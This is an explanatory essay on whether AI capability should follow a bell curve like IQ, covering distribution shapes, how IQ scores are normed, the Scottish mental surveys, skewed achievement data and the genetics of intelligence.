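# Should machine intelligence be expected to follow a bell curve, as human IQ does?

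## What does it mean to say that intelligence follows a distribution?

Scores on IQ tests form a bell curve. Most people score near 100, few above 130 and hardly anyone above 160. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also differ in ability, and anyone who forecasts how capable they will become has to assume something about how their abilities are distributed. Whether it is reasonable to assume that machines will follow the same curve as people depends on what gives the human curve its shape, and on whether similar causes affect the abilities of the AI systems that companies build.

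A distribution describes how often each value of some quantity occurs in a population. Its shape matters to forecasters mostly at the top end. Among a million people whose scores follow the IQ curve, the best scorer will typically be about 3 points ahead of the runner-up, and higher scores become steadily rarer. In other distributions, the highest value can be 1.5 times the second highest, or ten times. A forecaster who assumes a bell curve will therefore consider a machine far ahead of all the others nearly impossible, while someone who assumes a different distribution may consider it quite ordinary.

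Everyday talk about intelligence tends to blur these distinctions. In 2009 the historian Richard Carrier, commenting on predictions of a "Singularity" (runaway progress driven by machine intelligence), argued that high IQ does little to speed up technology, since even people "ten times smarter" than people like him make no more discoveries. In *Richard Carrier on the Singularity*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, commenters tried to work out what "ten times smarter" could mean. Their readings give very different results for someone who outscores 90% of the population, which is an IQ of about 119. Multiplying the score by ten gives 1,190, a score nobody has. If the phrase means ten times rarer, the person moves from the top 10% to the top 1%, an IQ of about 135. One commenter preferred to multiply the logarithm of the odds by ten, which gives a rarity of about one in 3 billion,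 or an IQ of roughly 193.

The most useful reply in the thread was that IQ ranks people relative to one another and does not measure an amount of anything. Other commenters compared it with a thermometer. Ten times as hot as 12°C is not 120°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. Counting from absolute zero, 12°C is 285 kelvin, and ten times that is about 2,580°C. Nobody has found an equivalent zero for intelligence. An IQ of 0 is only the point 6.7 standard deviations below the average. (The standard deviation, or SD, is the usual measure of spread and equals 15 IQ points.) Test designers also convert raw answers into scores in a way that helps to produce the bell curve, so its shape is weaker evidence about how ability is distributed than it looks.

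### Normal, lognormal, heavy-tailed and bimodal

The bell curve, or normal distribution, is symmetric and has thin tails, with about 68% of cases within one standard deviation of the mean. On the IQ scale, about 1 person in 6 scores above 115, 1 in 44 above 130, 1 in 740 above 145 and 1 in 31,600 above 160. The proportion shrinks by a larger factor with each further 15 points, falling by a factor of 7 from 115 to 130, 17 from 130 to 145 and 43 from 145 to 160.

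In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, and the quantity itself has a long tail to the right. The spread is a factor that multiplies or divides the middle value. If the middle value is 100 and the spread is a factor of 2, about 68% of cases lie between 50 and 200, 1 in 740 exceeds 800, and the mean is 127 because a few large values pull it up. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, give a real example from measurements of a chemical in 1,573 honey samples. The mean concentration was 10.1 milligrams per kilogram and the SD was 11.8, so a normal curve with those values would imply that a fifth of all honey has a negative concentration. The logarithms of the data fit a normal curve well.

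A tail is heavy when extreme cases are far more common than a normal distribution allows. A wide lognormal distribution has a heavy tail, and a power law has an even heavier one. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman contrasts human height with city sizes and personal fortunes. Heights cluster around a typical value, so nobody is 10 cm or 500 cm tall, while city sizes and fortunes have no typical value in that sense. For example, if the smallest possible value is 1 and the share of cases above any value x is 1/x^1.5, the mean is 3, but one case in a thousand exceeds 100 and one in a million exceeds 10,000. In such a population, the largest case is at least 1.6 times the second largest about half the time, regardless of the number of cases.

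A bimodal distribution has two separate peaks, usually because it mixes two kinds of case. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) proves that an equal mix of two normal groups with the same SD has two peaks only if the group means are more than 2 SDs apart. The combined curve can dip midway between the means only if both normal curves bend upward there, and a normal curve bends upward only beyond one SD from its mean. With an SD of 15, the means must be more than 30 points apart, so groups centred on 100 and 120 form one broad peak, while groups centred on 100 and 160 form two. The heights of men and women, long the standard textbook example of two peaks, don't meet the condition. In American survey data for people in their twenties, the means were 69.3 and 64.1 inches, a gap of 5.2 inches, and two peaks would require about 6.1.

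### Where bell curves come from

The usual explanation of bell curves is the central limit theorem, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in 1810. Put in words, the sum of many small independent influences is approximately normal, almost regardless of how each influence is distributed. In a formula, let X₁ to Xₙ be independent influences, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then:

(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ − nμ) / (σ√n) → N(0, 1) as n → ∞

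The top line is the total minus its expected value, the bottom line is the SD of the total, and N(0, 1) stands for the normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1. For example, count each head in a series of coin flips as 1 and each tail as 0, so that μ and σ are both 0.5. A hundred flips then have an expected total of 50 heads and an SD of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the normal curve puts about 68% of sets of 100 flips between 45 and 55 heads. Quanta Magazine's *The Math That Explains Why Bell Curves Are Everywhere* (2026) uses dice. The results of single rolls form a flat distribution from 1 to 6, but the averages of ten rolls form a bell curve around 3.5. Even the sum of four draws from a flat distribution comes close to a bell curve.

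The theorem has conditions, and the influences need not be identical for it to hold. According to the online notebook *Central Limit Theorem(s)* (2024), what matters is a growing number of effectively independent contributions, with no single one large enough to dominate and with correlations too weak for a fluctuation in one to shift all the rest. The contributions must also add. It is easy to see what happens when one of these requirements fails:

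- **Dependence.** If 99 coins always copied the first, the number of heads would be either 0 or 100. That is two peaks and no bell, in spite of the hundred coins.
- **Dominance.** Lyon, in *Why are Normal Distributions Normal?*, imagines a baker who measures water, salt and yeast precisely but judges the flour by eye. The weights of the loaves then mostly follow the baker's errors with flour, whatever shape those have.
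- **Multiplication.** Many small influences that multiply produce a lognormal distribution, because the logarithm of a product is a sum.
- **Heavy-tailed influences.** The theorem in this form needs a finite σ. The power law described above has none, and totals of such quantities keep a heavy tail however many of them go into the sum.

Limpert and Stahel argue that influences multiply more often than they add in living things, where growth multiplies the size already reached and the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the product of the concentrations. The difference is hard to see when effects are small. Increases of 2% and 3% make 5% if they add and 5.06% if they multiply, but doubling and tripling make a fourfold total if the gains add and a sixfold total if they multiply. A narrow lognormal distribution therefore looks almost exactly like a normal one, and human height fits both about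 equally well. So a bell curve in a population whose members differ only modestly cannot show whether the underlying influences add or multiply, though the distinction would be plain in a population with large differences.

In the LessWrong discussion *Richard Carrier on the Singularity*, one commenter held that the central limit theorem guarantees something close to a bell curve for human intelligence. Another answered that it does so "only subject to some major assumptions". The first conceded that some influences are large, but thought them rare and mostly harmful, so that the curve would merely have somewhat fatter tails. The next objection was that if advantages reinforce one another, their effects might not simply add up.

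Lyon makes a similar complaint about the sciences in general. Textbooks use the central limit theorem to explain why the strength of steel parts follows a bell curve, citing the percentages of manganese and chromium, the heat treatment and the machining. These factors are not themselves strengths, so they can't be added together to give the strength of a part. Some other list of factors, suitably transformed, might work, but Lyon argues that people who offer this explanation have rarely produced one. This seems right, and it applies with some force to intelligence, where the factors are less well understood than in steel. Intelligence may still follow a bell curve, but naming many causes is not enough to predict that it does.

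Even when every condition holds, the theorem is least reliable in the far tail, the part forecasters most want to use, so a curve fitted to ordinary cases may predict extreme ones poorly. For example, ten dice total 60 about once in 60 million throws. The normal curve that fits the same dice well near the middle implies about once in 350,000, an error of more than a hundredfold.

### Population, scale and process

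A statement such as "intelligence is normally distributed" is incomplete unless it specifies which cases it covers, what scale it uses, and what process generated the cases.

The shape of a distribution can change with the choice of population, even if no individual changes. Adult women's heights form a bell curve. Adding men makes the curve wider and flatter on top, and adding children would stretch it toward the short end. The shape also depends on who happens to be in the sample, particularly when the sample is small. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students standing in rows by height. The rows form two peaks, although all of the students were men.

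Scale is the harder issue. Suppose ten people spend a month on a large collection of puzzles, and an examiner records how many each person solves and the base-10 logarithm of that number.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 15 | 30 | 46 | 64 | 87 | 116 | 156 | 217 | 330 | 664 |
| Logarithm | 1.18 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 1.94 | 2.06 | 2.19 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.82 |

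The raw puzzle scores have the long right tail of a lognormal distribution. Their mean is about 172, seven of the ten people fall below it, and the SD of 198 is larger than the mean. J is 334 puzzles ahead of I, which is more than half the distance from the lowest score to the highest. The logarithms of the same scores form a bell shape that is symmetric around a mean of 2.00, with an SD of 0.49. On this scale, J's lead over I is 0.30, the same as B's lead over A.

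Both rows are correct and give the same ranking, but J is an outlier in only one of them. If a client pays by the puzzle, the first row is relevant and J is worth two of I. If the question is how much their talent differs, there is no reason to prefer either row, because nobody knows whether talent increases in proportion to the number of puzzles, to its logarithm or to something else. A commenter in the Carrier thread made this point, arguing that a lognormal result is uninteresting because one could always call the logarithm "intelligence".

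Some scales, such as hours, money or problems solved, have a meaning of their own, and a skewed shape on one of them is a fact about the world. Lyon discusses a physical example using length and weight. If objects of the same form and density have lengths of 8, 10 and 12 cm, their lengths are evenly spaced, but their weights, in the ratio 512 to 1,000 to 1,728, are not. Length and weight therefore cannot both be normally distributed. Since they are equally natural things to measure, it would be a mistake to ask which one shows the true shape of the population.

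The shape of a distribution alone does not reveal the process that produced it. A rough bell curve can come from adding many small influences, from multiplying them, or from an examiner adjusting scores to fit one. Without knowing the process, we have no grounds to expect a bell curve in a new population, and AI systems are a new population made by a very different process.

### How an AI model comes about

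A model is one trained AI system. Its developers begin with an architecture, which specifies how many simple calculating units a neural network has, how they connect, and how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, control what they do. A random seed, a number fed to the computer's random number generator, determines the parameters' starting values and the order of the training data. For a language model, those data are mostly text and computer code. In each training step, the network predicts the next fragment of a batch of text, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Large models go through many such steps.

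Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For language models of the usual design, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on human ratings, and on mathematics or programming tasks whose results a computer can check. This later training can considerably change what a model can do without changing its architecture.

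Training a model produces a file of parameters. A company runs the model by loading this file onto its computers, and a popular model may have millions of running copies at once. The copies all have the same parameters, but they differ in the instructions and documents users give them, the random draws used in choosing their words, and the amount of computing time used for each answer.

Researchers rarely have to decide what to count when they study human intelligence, because each person has one brain and counts once. With AI, they could choose from at least three populations. They could train a model a thousand times with the same recipe but different random seeds, collect all the models that companies have released, or count every copy running at a given time. A widely used model would count once in the second population, but its copies could make up most of the third.

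## Is human intelligence really normally distributed, or do the tests make it so?

IQ scores are normally distributed because test designers deliberately calculate them that way. Raw totals, meaning the number of correct answers, are often close to normal before anyone converts them to IQ scores, and surveys can show their shape. The ability behind the answers may also be normally distributed, but that is much harder to test because nobody has units for it.

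### From answers to an IQ

Test designers start with more questions than they need and try them out on volunteers. They drop questions that almost everyone or almost nobody can answer, and questions on which people with high total scores do no better than people with low ones. The remaining questions usually run from easy to hard. A person's raw score is the number of correct answers, sometimes with extra credit for speed.

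A raw score of 52 means little by itself, so the designers give the test to a norm sample, typically a few thousand people who resemble the national population in age, sex and education. They find out where each raw score ranks among people of the same age, and then replace that rank with the number that holds the same rank on a normal curve:

IQ = 100 + 15 × z(p)

Here p is the share of the age group with a lower raw score, and z(p) is the point on the normal curve with the same share below it, measured in SDs from the mean. Someone who outscores 84% of the age group is 1 SD above the mean and gets an IQ of 115. Someone who outscores 97.7% is 2 SDs above and gets 130.

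This procedure turns raw scores with any distribution into a bell curve. If the ten people who solved between 15 and 664 puzzles each stand for a tenth of the population, their IQs are 75, 84, 90, 94, 98, 102, 106, 110, 116 and 125. J's lead of 334 puzzles over I becomes a lead of 9 points, and it would still be 9 points if J had solved a million puzzles.

Another conversion subtracts the average raw score, divides by the SD, multiplies by 15 and adds 100. This changes the units but not the shape of the distribution. A would get 88, I 112 and J 137, so the long right tail would remain. Researchers sometimes report scores of this kind as IQs too, and only these can show whether people's results form a bell curve without being forced into one by the conversion.

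At the top of the scale, even the ranks are partly guesswork. The norm sample for the second edition of the Differential Ability Scales, a test for children, included 3,480 children. In a group that size, a normal curve predicts about 0.1 children above 160, yet the scale runs up to 170, a score that about one child in 650,000 should reach. Designers get such scores by extending the pattern they found among ordinary children. *Experts Weigh In* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who complained that IQ is circular for a similar reason. He said its makers declare that the test measures intelligence, "which is now normally distributed (via the calibration curve)".

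### From mental age to the deviation IQ

Early tests had no such conversion. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published an intelligence test in France in 1905, and their 1908 revision gave each child a mental age, the age at which the average child does equally well. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. Lewis Terman adopted the idea for the Stanford–Binet, a 1916 American revision of Binet and Simon's test, and multiplied the result by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120.

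This ratio doesn't force scores into a bell curve. It gives a child who is one year ahead a score of 120 at age five but only 110 at age ten. The ratio doesn't work for adults, because average performance doesn't keep rising with age, so it makes little sense to say that a bright 40-year-old performs like an average 60-year-old. David Wechsler's Wechsler–Bellevue Scale of 1939 replaced the ratio with the deviation IQ, which measures how far a person's score is from the average for their age group. The Stanford–Binet test made the same change in 1960.

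Ratio IQs and deviation IQs are not interchangeable at the top of the scale. A five-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old has a ratio IQ of 200, but on a normal curve only about one person in 76 billion would have a deviation IQ that high. Some claims about extraordinary historical IQs come from confusing the two.

Psychologists were arguing about the bell curve well before Wechsler. Boring (1920), in *The logic of the normal law of error in mental measurement*, objected to building mental measurement on an assumed normal curve. Researchers could rank people and use medians and quartiles, but they had no grounds for treating the steps on a test's scale as equal. If the steps are unequal, the shape of the distribution means very little.

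Edward Thorndike, the leading American figure in educational measurement, took the opposite view, that intelligence would prove exactly normal on a scale of truly equal units. According to Goertzel, in *The Myth of the Bell Curve*, Thorndike even averaged people's scores on eleven intelligence tests to get a better fit. In *Is Intelligence Distributed Normally?* (1963), the British psychologist Cyril Burt described how the argument became circular. When a distribution was not normal, he recalled, Thorndike's followers tended to declare that its units could not be equal. Boring's objection seems decisive against this. A researcher who uses the normal curve to decide which units are equal can't then present a normal curve as a discovery.

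### Why adding up answers produces a bell

Raw test totals are better evidence than IQ scores, because test makers haven't yet adjusted them to fit a normal curve. But a total is a sum of many answers, and sums tend towards a normal curve for reasons that may have nothing to do with people's abilities.

Goertzel gives the extreme case, in which everyone guesses. If thousands of people answer 100 questions at random, each with four options, their totals form a bell curve around 25 with a standard deviation of 4.3, because there are far more ways to get 25 questions right than 5 or 60. Goertzel concludes that the more error a test contains, the more likely its scores are to look normal, so a close fit to a bell curve may be a sign of a poor test.

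Answers on real tests are correlated, because someone who can solve one hard problem is more likely to solve the next. Scores often still form a bell shape, which can hide a very different distribution of ability. Suppose that half of a population gets any given question right 40% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. On a test of 20 questions, the two groups average 8 and 12 correct answers, and chance gives the scores within each group an SD of about 2.2. The averages are less than 2 SDs apart, which is too close to produce two peaks by the rule that Schilling and colleagues proved for heights, so the two groups' combined scores form one broad hump.

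A longer test would reveal the two groups. With 100 questions, their averages are 40 and 60 and the SD within each group is 4.9, so the scores form two peaks. The gap between the groups grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. Adding more questions of the same kind therefore doesn't guarantee a bell curve. As the test gets longer, the shape of the score distribution approaches that of the test-takers' underlying chances of success.

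Variety in the questions, by contrast, tends to make the distribution of total scores more symmetric. *Population sex differences in IQ at age 11* (Deary, Thorpe and colleagues, 2003) describes the main test in the Scottish Mental Survey of 1932, which had 75 questions. Fourteen asked children to follow directions, 11 dealt with words of the same or opposite meaning, 10 with classifying words and 8 with analogies, and the rest included arithmetic, proverbs, spatial problems and codes. These call on partly separate skills. Even if each skill had a lopsided distribution, the total over a dozen of them would be less lopsided, because few children are at the extreme on all of them.

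The difficulty of a test also affects the shape of its scores. In an easier test on the same day, children had one minute to number simple drawings of doors, tables, chairs, wheelbarrows and garden rollers. The designers expected most children to get full marks, which would put the peak at the top of the scale. A test that was far too hard would have put it at the bottom. To get a peak in the middle, test designers need questions of the right difficulty for the middle of the population, and they usually choose them with that in mind.

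Intelligence test scores do reflect lasting differences between people, so Goertzel's suspicion goes too far if it means that their bell curves are mostly noise. After the 1932 survey, researchers retested 1,000 of the children individually with the Stanford–Binet test. Deary and colleagues report that the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 for boys and 0.78 for girls. Scores at age 11 also correlated at more than 0.6 with scores on the same test at about age 80. Random guessing would give correlations near zero. The bell shape may still owe a good deal to the choice of questions.

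### What scores look like before conversion

Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ normally distributed (i.e., is it really a 'bell curve')?*, studied this question with data from Clearer Thinking, a website that offers psychological tests. They used scores from 1,853 people recruited through a platform for study participants. They left out volunteers from social media, who were younger, mostly male and above average in IQ. They calculated each person's IQ as a weighted average of results on many tasks and did not adjust the scores to fit a particular distribution.

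The scores looked normal. The share of people below a given score never differed from the normal curve by more than 1.9 percentage points, and a standard statistical test found no significant departure (p = 0.53). With a sample of this size, a difference is significant on that test only if it exceeds about 3.2 points. If the researchers took the curve's mean and SD from the same sample, the proper threshold would be closer to 2.1 points, only slightly above the observed difference.

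The test can also barely detect departures from a normal curve in the tails. A normal curve puts two or three of the 1,853 people above 145. If there had been 25, ten times as many as expected, the difference would have been only about 1.2 percentage points, and the test would probably have missed it. Erceg and colleagues point out that weighted averages tend towards a bell shape anyway, and they leave open how much of the result comes from intelligence.

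Larger samples show that the fit is imperfect. On June 1, 1932, Scottish schools tested 87,498 children born in 1921, over 95% of that age group in the country. They repeated the testing in June 1947 with children born in 1936, 70,805 of them according to *The Impact of Childhood Intelligence on Later Life* (Deary, Whiteman and colleagues, 2004). Hardly any other data on intelligence come so close to covering a whole population, which removes most of the risk of bias from who volunteers.

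Johnson, Carothers and Deary (2008), in *Sex Differences in Variability in General Intelligence*, found that scores in both surveys departed substantially from the normal curve. The average score was 100 but the most common score was about 105, and scores were more spread out below the peak than above it. They proposed that the scores combine two roughly normal distributions, one for most children and one for children with genetic or environmental conditions that cause intellectual disability.

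An excess of low scores is plausible, but the mixture can hardly explain all of a 5-point gap between the peak and the average. If the main group is centred on 105, bringing the overall average down to 100 would take 10% of all children with an average score of 55, or 20% with an average of 80. But intellectual disability affects perhaps only 1% to 3% of people.

The test may account for some of the lopsidedness. In their analysis of the 1932 survey, Deary and colleagues turned total raw scores into IQs using the gentler conversion, which keeps the shape of the distribution. Their highest band of scores runs from 130 to 140, whereas a normal curve would put about 300 of the 79,376 children above 140. The test seems to have had too few hard questions to separate the best children from the very good ones, which would compress the upper half of the curve. The children with the lowest scores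 had plenty of room to differ.

Burt's paper, by contrast, found more children with very high scores than a normal curve predicts. Burt pooled the Stanford–Binet results of 4,665 schoolchildren. More than 10% had IQs under 80, while only 7.7% had IQs over 120. Burt then removed 142 children whose low scores might have come from illness, injury or bad surroundings, and rescaled the other scores to an SD of 15. The lower half was still slightly wider than the upper half, with SDs of 15.4 and 14.8. The distribution also had too sharp a peak and too many children in both tails for a normal curve.

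A more flexible curve fitted much better, and Burt used it to estimate that about 342 children per million have IQs above 160, compared with 32 per million on the normal curve. Among the 4,523 remaining children, that amounts to one or two cases, against an expected 0.14 on the normal curve. The estimate thus depends on a handful of children and on the formula Burt chose for extending the curve. Burt also combined several batches of children. If the batches differed in spread, pooling them would produce a sharp peak and long tails even if IQ were normally distributed within each batch.

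A more serious reason for caution is that critics accused Burt, after his death in 1971, of falsifying data and inventing research assistants, as Bensman (2010) recounts in *Destruction of the Normal Paradigm*. The British Psychological Society concluded in 1979 that Burt was a fraud, but announced in 1992 that it no longer had a collective view on the allegations. The main accusations concerned Burt's work on the inheritance of intelligence, and the psychologist Hans Eysenck thought Burt's conclusion about the shape of the curve was probably right. Even so, Burt's data are weak evidence unless someone else confirms them.

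*The Unicorn, the Normal Curve, and Other Improbable Creatures* (Micceri, 1989), the widest survey of real test scores, examined 440 distributions of scores from large samples on educational and psychological tests. All 440 differed significantly from a normal distribution, though in a large sample even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The variety of their shapes is stronger evidence against normality. Some were strongly lopsided, some had several peaks, and their tails ranged from much thinner than normal to much heavier. Adding up answers therefore does not reliably produce a normal curve, and the bell curve of a broad intelligence test depends on its designers including many kinds of question at suitable levels of difficulty.

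### The distribution of achievement

Records of what people accomplish usually fit a power law better than a bell curve. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) compared the two fits in 198 datasets covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and the power law was closer in 186 of them.

One set covered 25,006 researchers who published in the five leading agriculture journals between January 2000 and June 2009. They averaged 1.9 papers each, with a standard deviation of 2.5. On a normal curve, about 35 would have had more than 9.5 papers, but 460 had ten or more. The curve would also give over a fifth of the researchers a negative number of papers. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, 64 had more than ten nominations, compared with the 5 expected under a normal curve. Across all 54 academic fields in the study, the top 5% of researchers produced 26% of the output.

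Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that extreme results of this kind often come from how researchers measure performance. They argued that a suitable measure should reflect what people do, combine several kinds of behaviour, include all performers and all levels of performance, cover a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and be free of distortion by people's motives. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations, they showed cases in which measures that failed these criteria gave a skewed distribution, while those that met them better gave one closer to normal.

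Several of these objections are right. Agricultural researchers who never published in a leading journal are missing from the data, as are musicians who never got a Grammy nomination. Leaving out everyone below a high threshold makes even a normal distribution look lopsided. Of all people with IQs above 130, only about 6% exceed 145 and 0.14% exceed 160, so a graph of this group peaks at the left edge and falls to the right. But the tail is still thin, so this kind of selection can explain a lopsided shape more easily than extreme values.

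O'Boyle and Aguinis anticipated the objection that some people have longer careers. They looked at penalties and similar lapses by 1,419 athletes on 67 teams in a single season, and the power law still fitted 52 of the teams better than a bell curve did. Beck and colleagues' opposing result comes partly from the requirement that a measure combine several kinds of behaviour, because combining them pushes scores towards a bell curve, as it does in an IQ test.

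The power law itself is doubtful, because it was compared only with the normal curve, which was bound to fit poorly to counts that bunch near zero. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, argue that a power law does not follow from the evidence, and they include the lognormal distribution in their comparison. The computer scientist Allen Downey thinks that accomplishment in many fields is lognormal, which would explain why the best performers are often far ahead of the second best. It seems safe to say that output is often strongly skewed, but researchers still dispute which family of curves describes it.

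### How a normal ability could give such unequal results

Skewed achievement does not show that ability is skewed. Suppose ability is normally distributed and each additional SD doubles what a person produces. Someone 3 SDs above the mean then produces eight times as much as the average person, and someone 3 SDs below produces an eighth as much. Output is therefore lognormal, even though ability is normal.

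Work with several stages can have this effect. To publish a paper, a researcher has to find a good problem, get money, carry out the study, write it up and satisfy the reviewers. If publishing requires success at every stage, the chances multiply. A researcher who is only 30% more likely than a colleague to succeed at each of the five stages will publish about 3.7 times as many papers from the same number of attempts.

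Skewed results can arise even without differences in ability. The data of O'Boyle and Aguinis include 8,976 members of the US House of Representatives, who served an average of 3.42 terms. If terms served followed a normal curve, at most 13 members would have served more than 13 terms, but 173 did. If all members were equally able and each had a 71% chance of returning after every term, the average would be the same, and about 100 would serve more than 13 terms through luck alone. That is fewer than 173, but much closer than the normal curve's estimate.

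A task can also make people's results more alike than their abilities. The textbook passage *The Nature of the Performance Distribution* mentions factory workers who can't work faster than the assembly line, so their output will be nearly equal even if their abilities are not. The distribution of results therefore depends heavily on the task, and we can't infer the distribution of ability directly from the results.

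### How much of the curve belongs to people

The bell curve partly reflects a fact about people. On broad tests with many kinds of question, most people score near the middle, and gradually fewer get higher or lower scores. The Scottish surveys covered nearly everyone of a given age and found no second peak or gap in the middle of the range. The test designers could influence where the peak fell, but they could not have produced differences between children that persisted to age 80.

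For scores between about 70 and 130, a normal curve is a fair approximation to how people do on such tests, though there are probably somewhat more low scores than the curve predicts. The exact symmetry of published IQs comes from the conversion. Above about 145 there is very little evidence for any shape. The 1932 survey had too few hard questions, Burt's figures rest on one or two children and his reputation is uncertain, and ordinary norm samples are too small. Test designers therefore calculate the rarity of an IQ of 160 from a formula, and hardly anyone has checked it by counting.

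More data would not settle whether ability itself is normally distributed, because the shape of the distribution depends on the choice of scale, as it did with the puzzle scores. A reason to prefer one scale would have to come from outside the tests, such as an account of how genes and environment combine to produce the ability.

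## What biological causes would produce a bell curve?

In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed how heredity could produce a bell curve in a trait. His argument would apply to mental ability even if nobody had invented IQ tests. It also gives a reason to prefer the scale of ability on which the separate influences add up. Whether intelligence has such a scale depends on whether the influences on it are numerous, small and additive.

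### Fisher's argument

Early in the twentieth century, biologists had two accounts of heredity that seemed to conflict. Gregor Mendel's pea plants inherited their traits in discrete units, so a plant had either purple or white flowers. Francis Galton's measurements of human height showed a smooth range. Fisher reconciled them by supposing that a trait such as height depends on many of Mendel's units, whose small effects add together.

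Suppose an imaginary trait depends on 1,000 sites in the genome. Each site has two equally common variants, one of which raises the trait by the same small amount at every site. A person inherits one copy of each site from each parent, which makes 2,000 copies, and the number of favourable ones behaves like the number of heads in 2,000 coin flips. The mean is 1,000 and the SD is 0.5 × √2,000, or about 22. Someone 3 SDs above the mean, the equivalent of an IQ of 145, has about 1,067 favourable copies, only 67 more than average, and about 933 unfavourable ones.

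A typical parent has one copy of each variant at about 500 of the 1,000 sites, and passes on one or the other at random to each child. At the remaining sites the parent's two copies are the same, so every child inherits the same variant from that parent. The two parents together therefore contribute the equivalent of 1,000 coin flips, with an SD of about 16. Brothers and sisters vary around their parents' average nearly as much as strangers vary around the population average. The variance, which is the square of the SD, is 500 in the population and 250 within a single family, so half of all the genetic variation occurs among full siblings.

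Children of exceptional parents vary almost as much as other children, but around a higher average. If both parents have 1,067 favourable copies, each has one favourable and one unfavourable copy at about 498 sites, rather than 500.

Geneticists call the limiting case, in which infinitely many sites each have a vanishingly small effect, the infinitesimal model. *The infinitesimal model with dominance* (Barton, 2022) describes a version in which a trait is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part. Among the children of one couple, the genetic part is normally distributed around the parents' average, with a variance that does not depend on the parents' own values.

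A bell curve within each family does not guarantee one in the whole population. According to *Analysis of the steady solutions of the Fisher's infinitesimal model* (2026), mathematicians have proved the bell curve within families, but many biologists also assume one across the population, and nobody fully understands when that assumption is valid. If people choose partners at random and the trait has no effect on how many children they have, averaging two parents leaves only a quarter of the parents' generation's lopsidedness among the children, and a sixty-fourth after three generations. Natural selection can keep creating new lopsidedness, so a bell curve is less certain for traits that affect survival or family size.

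The shape of the curve also depends on the environment. Nutrition, illness, schooling, conversation at home and accidents of brain development affect test scores. If these influences are also numerous, small and additive, their total is close to normal, and so is the sum of the genetic and environmental parts.

### How many variants there are

Researchers first looked for genes with large effects on intelligence by testing a few likely candidates. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that these studies produced almost no results that others could replicate. The partial exception is a variant of the APOE gene, which is associated with slightly lower scores at older ages and accounts for about 1% of the variance in scores at those ages. No other common variant comes close to that, so none of them dominates their combined effect.

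Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of many people at hundreds of thousands or millions of sites and test each site for a correlation with scores, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which genes matter. In 2011, the first such study of intelligence with more than 3,000 people detected no correlation at any individual site, because the effects were too small for a sample of that size.

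Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals identifies new genetic and functional links*, combined 14 groups of participants and tested 9.3 million variants. They found 205 regions of the genome that correlate with intelligence, up from a previous count of 18, and linked them to 1,016 genes. Among the variants that alter a protein, each copy was associated with a difference of 0.01 to 0.08 SDs, or 0.15 to 1.2 IQ points. The sum of the estimated effects of each person's variants explained at most 5.2% of the variance in new samples. Around the same time, *A combined analysis of genetically correlated traits identifies 187 loci* reached a similar count by pooling data on intelligence and education.

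The number of genetic variants associated with intelligence has kept rising as samples have grown. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (2025) used UK Biobank, a health database of about half a million British volunteers, many of whom never took its reasoning test. The researchers estimated the missing scores from 82 other characteristics, which increased the sample from about 270,000 people to more than 450,000 and the number of associated variants from 385 to 608. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates* reports 3,842 regions of the genome, but this count is not directly comparable because it concerns a factor common to six traits related to cognition.

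A rough calculation suggests how many remain. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 UK Biobank participants. Across 34 traits, the average common variant it identified explained 0.023% of the variance. If the variants behind intelligence were that size, it would take more than 1,400 of them to explain the 33% of variance in reasoning scores that the study attributed to DNA. Studies find the largest effects first, so the real number is probably several thousand. Unlike the variants in the example with 1,000 sites, real ones differ in frequency and effect, but the central limit theorem does not require them to be identical.

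### How much of the variation is genetic

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance within one population that is associated with genetic differences. It applies only to that population in its circumstances and cannot explain differences between populations. Researchers' estimates of the heritability of intelligence still differ by a factor of two or more.

The high estimates of heritability come mostly from twin studies. *Discontinuity in the genetic and environmental causes of the intellectual disability spectrum* (Reichenberg, Cederlöf and colleagues, 2015) used test scores of Swedish conscripts, which correlated at 0.83 for identical twins and 0.57 for same-sex fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their inherited variants and fraternal twins share about half, so doubling the difference between the correlations gives a heritability of roughly 0.52. A fuller model in the paper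 gave 0.55. The method assumes that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins.

Estimates from DNA were much lower. Savage and colleagues got 0.19 from common variants, and the gap became known as missing heritability. Many geneticists suspected that rare variants would explain the gap. Wainschtein and colleagues included variants that make up as little as 0.01% of the copies in a population, which raised the estimate for UK Biobank's reasoning test to 0.33. They got 0.41 when they compared relatives in the same database, and the difference may be chance (p = 0.08).

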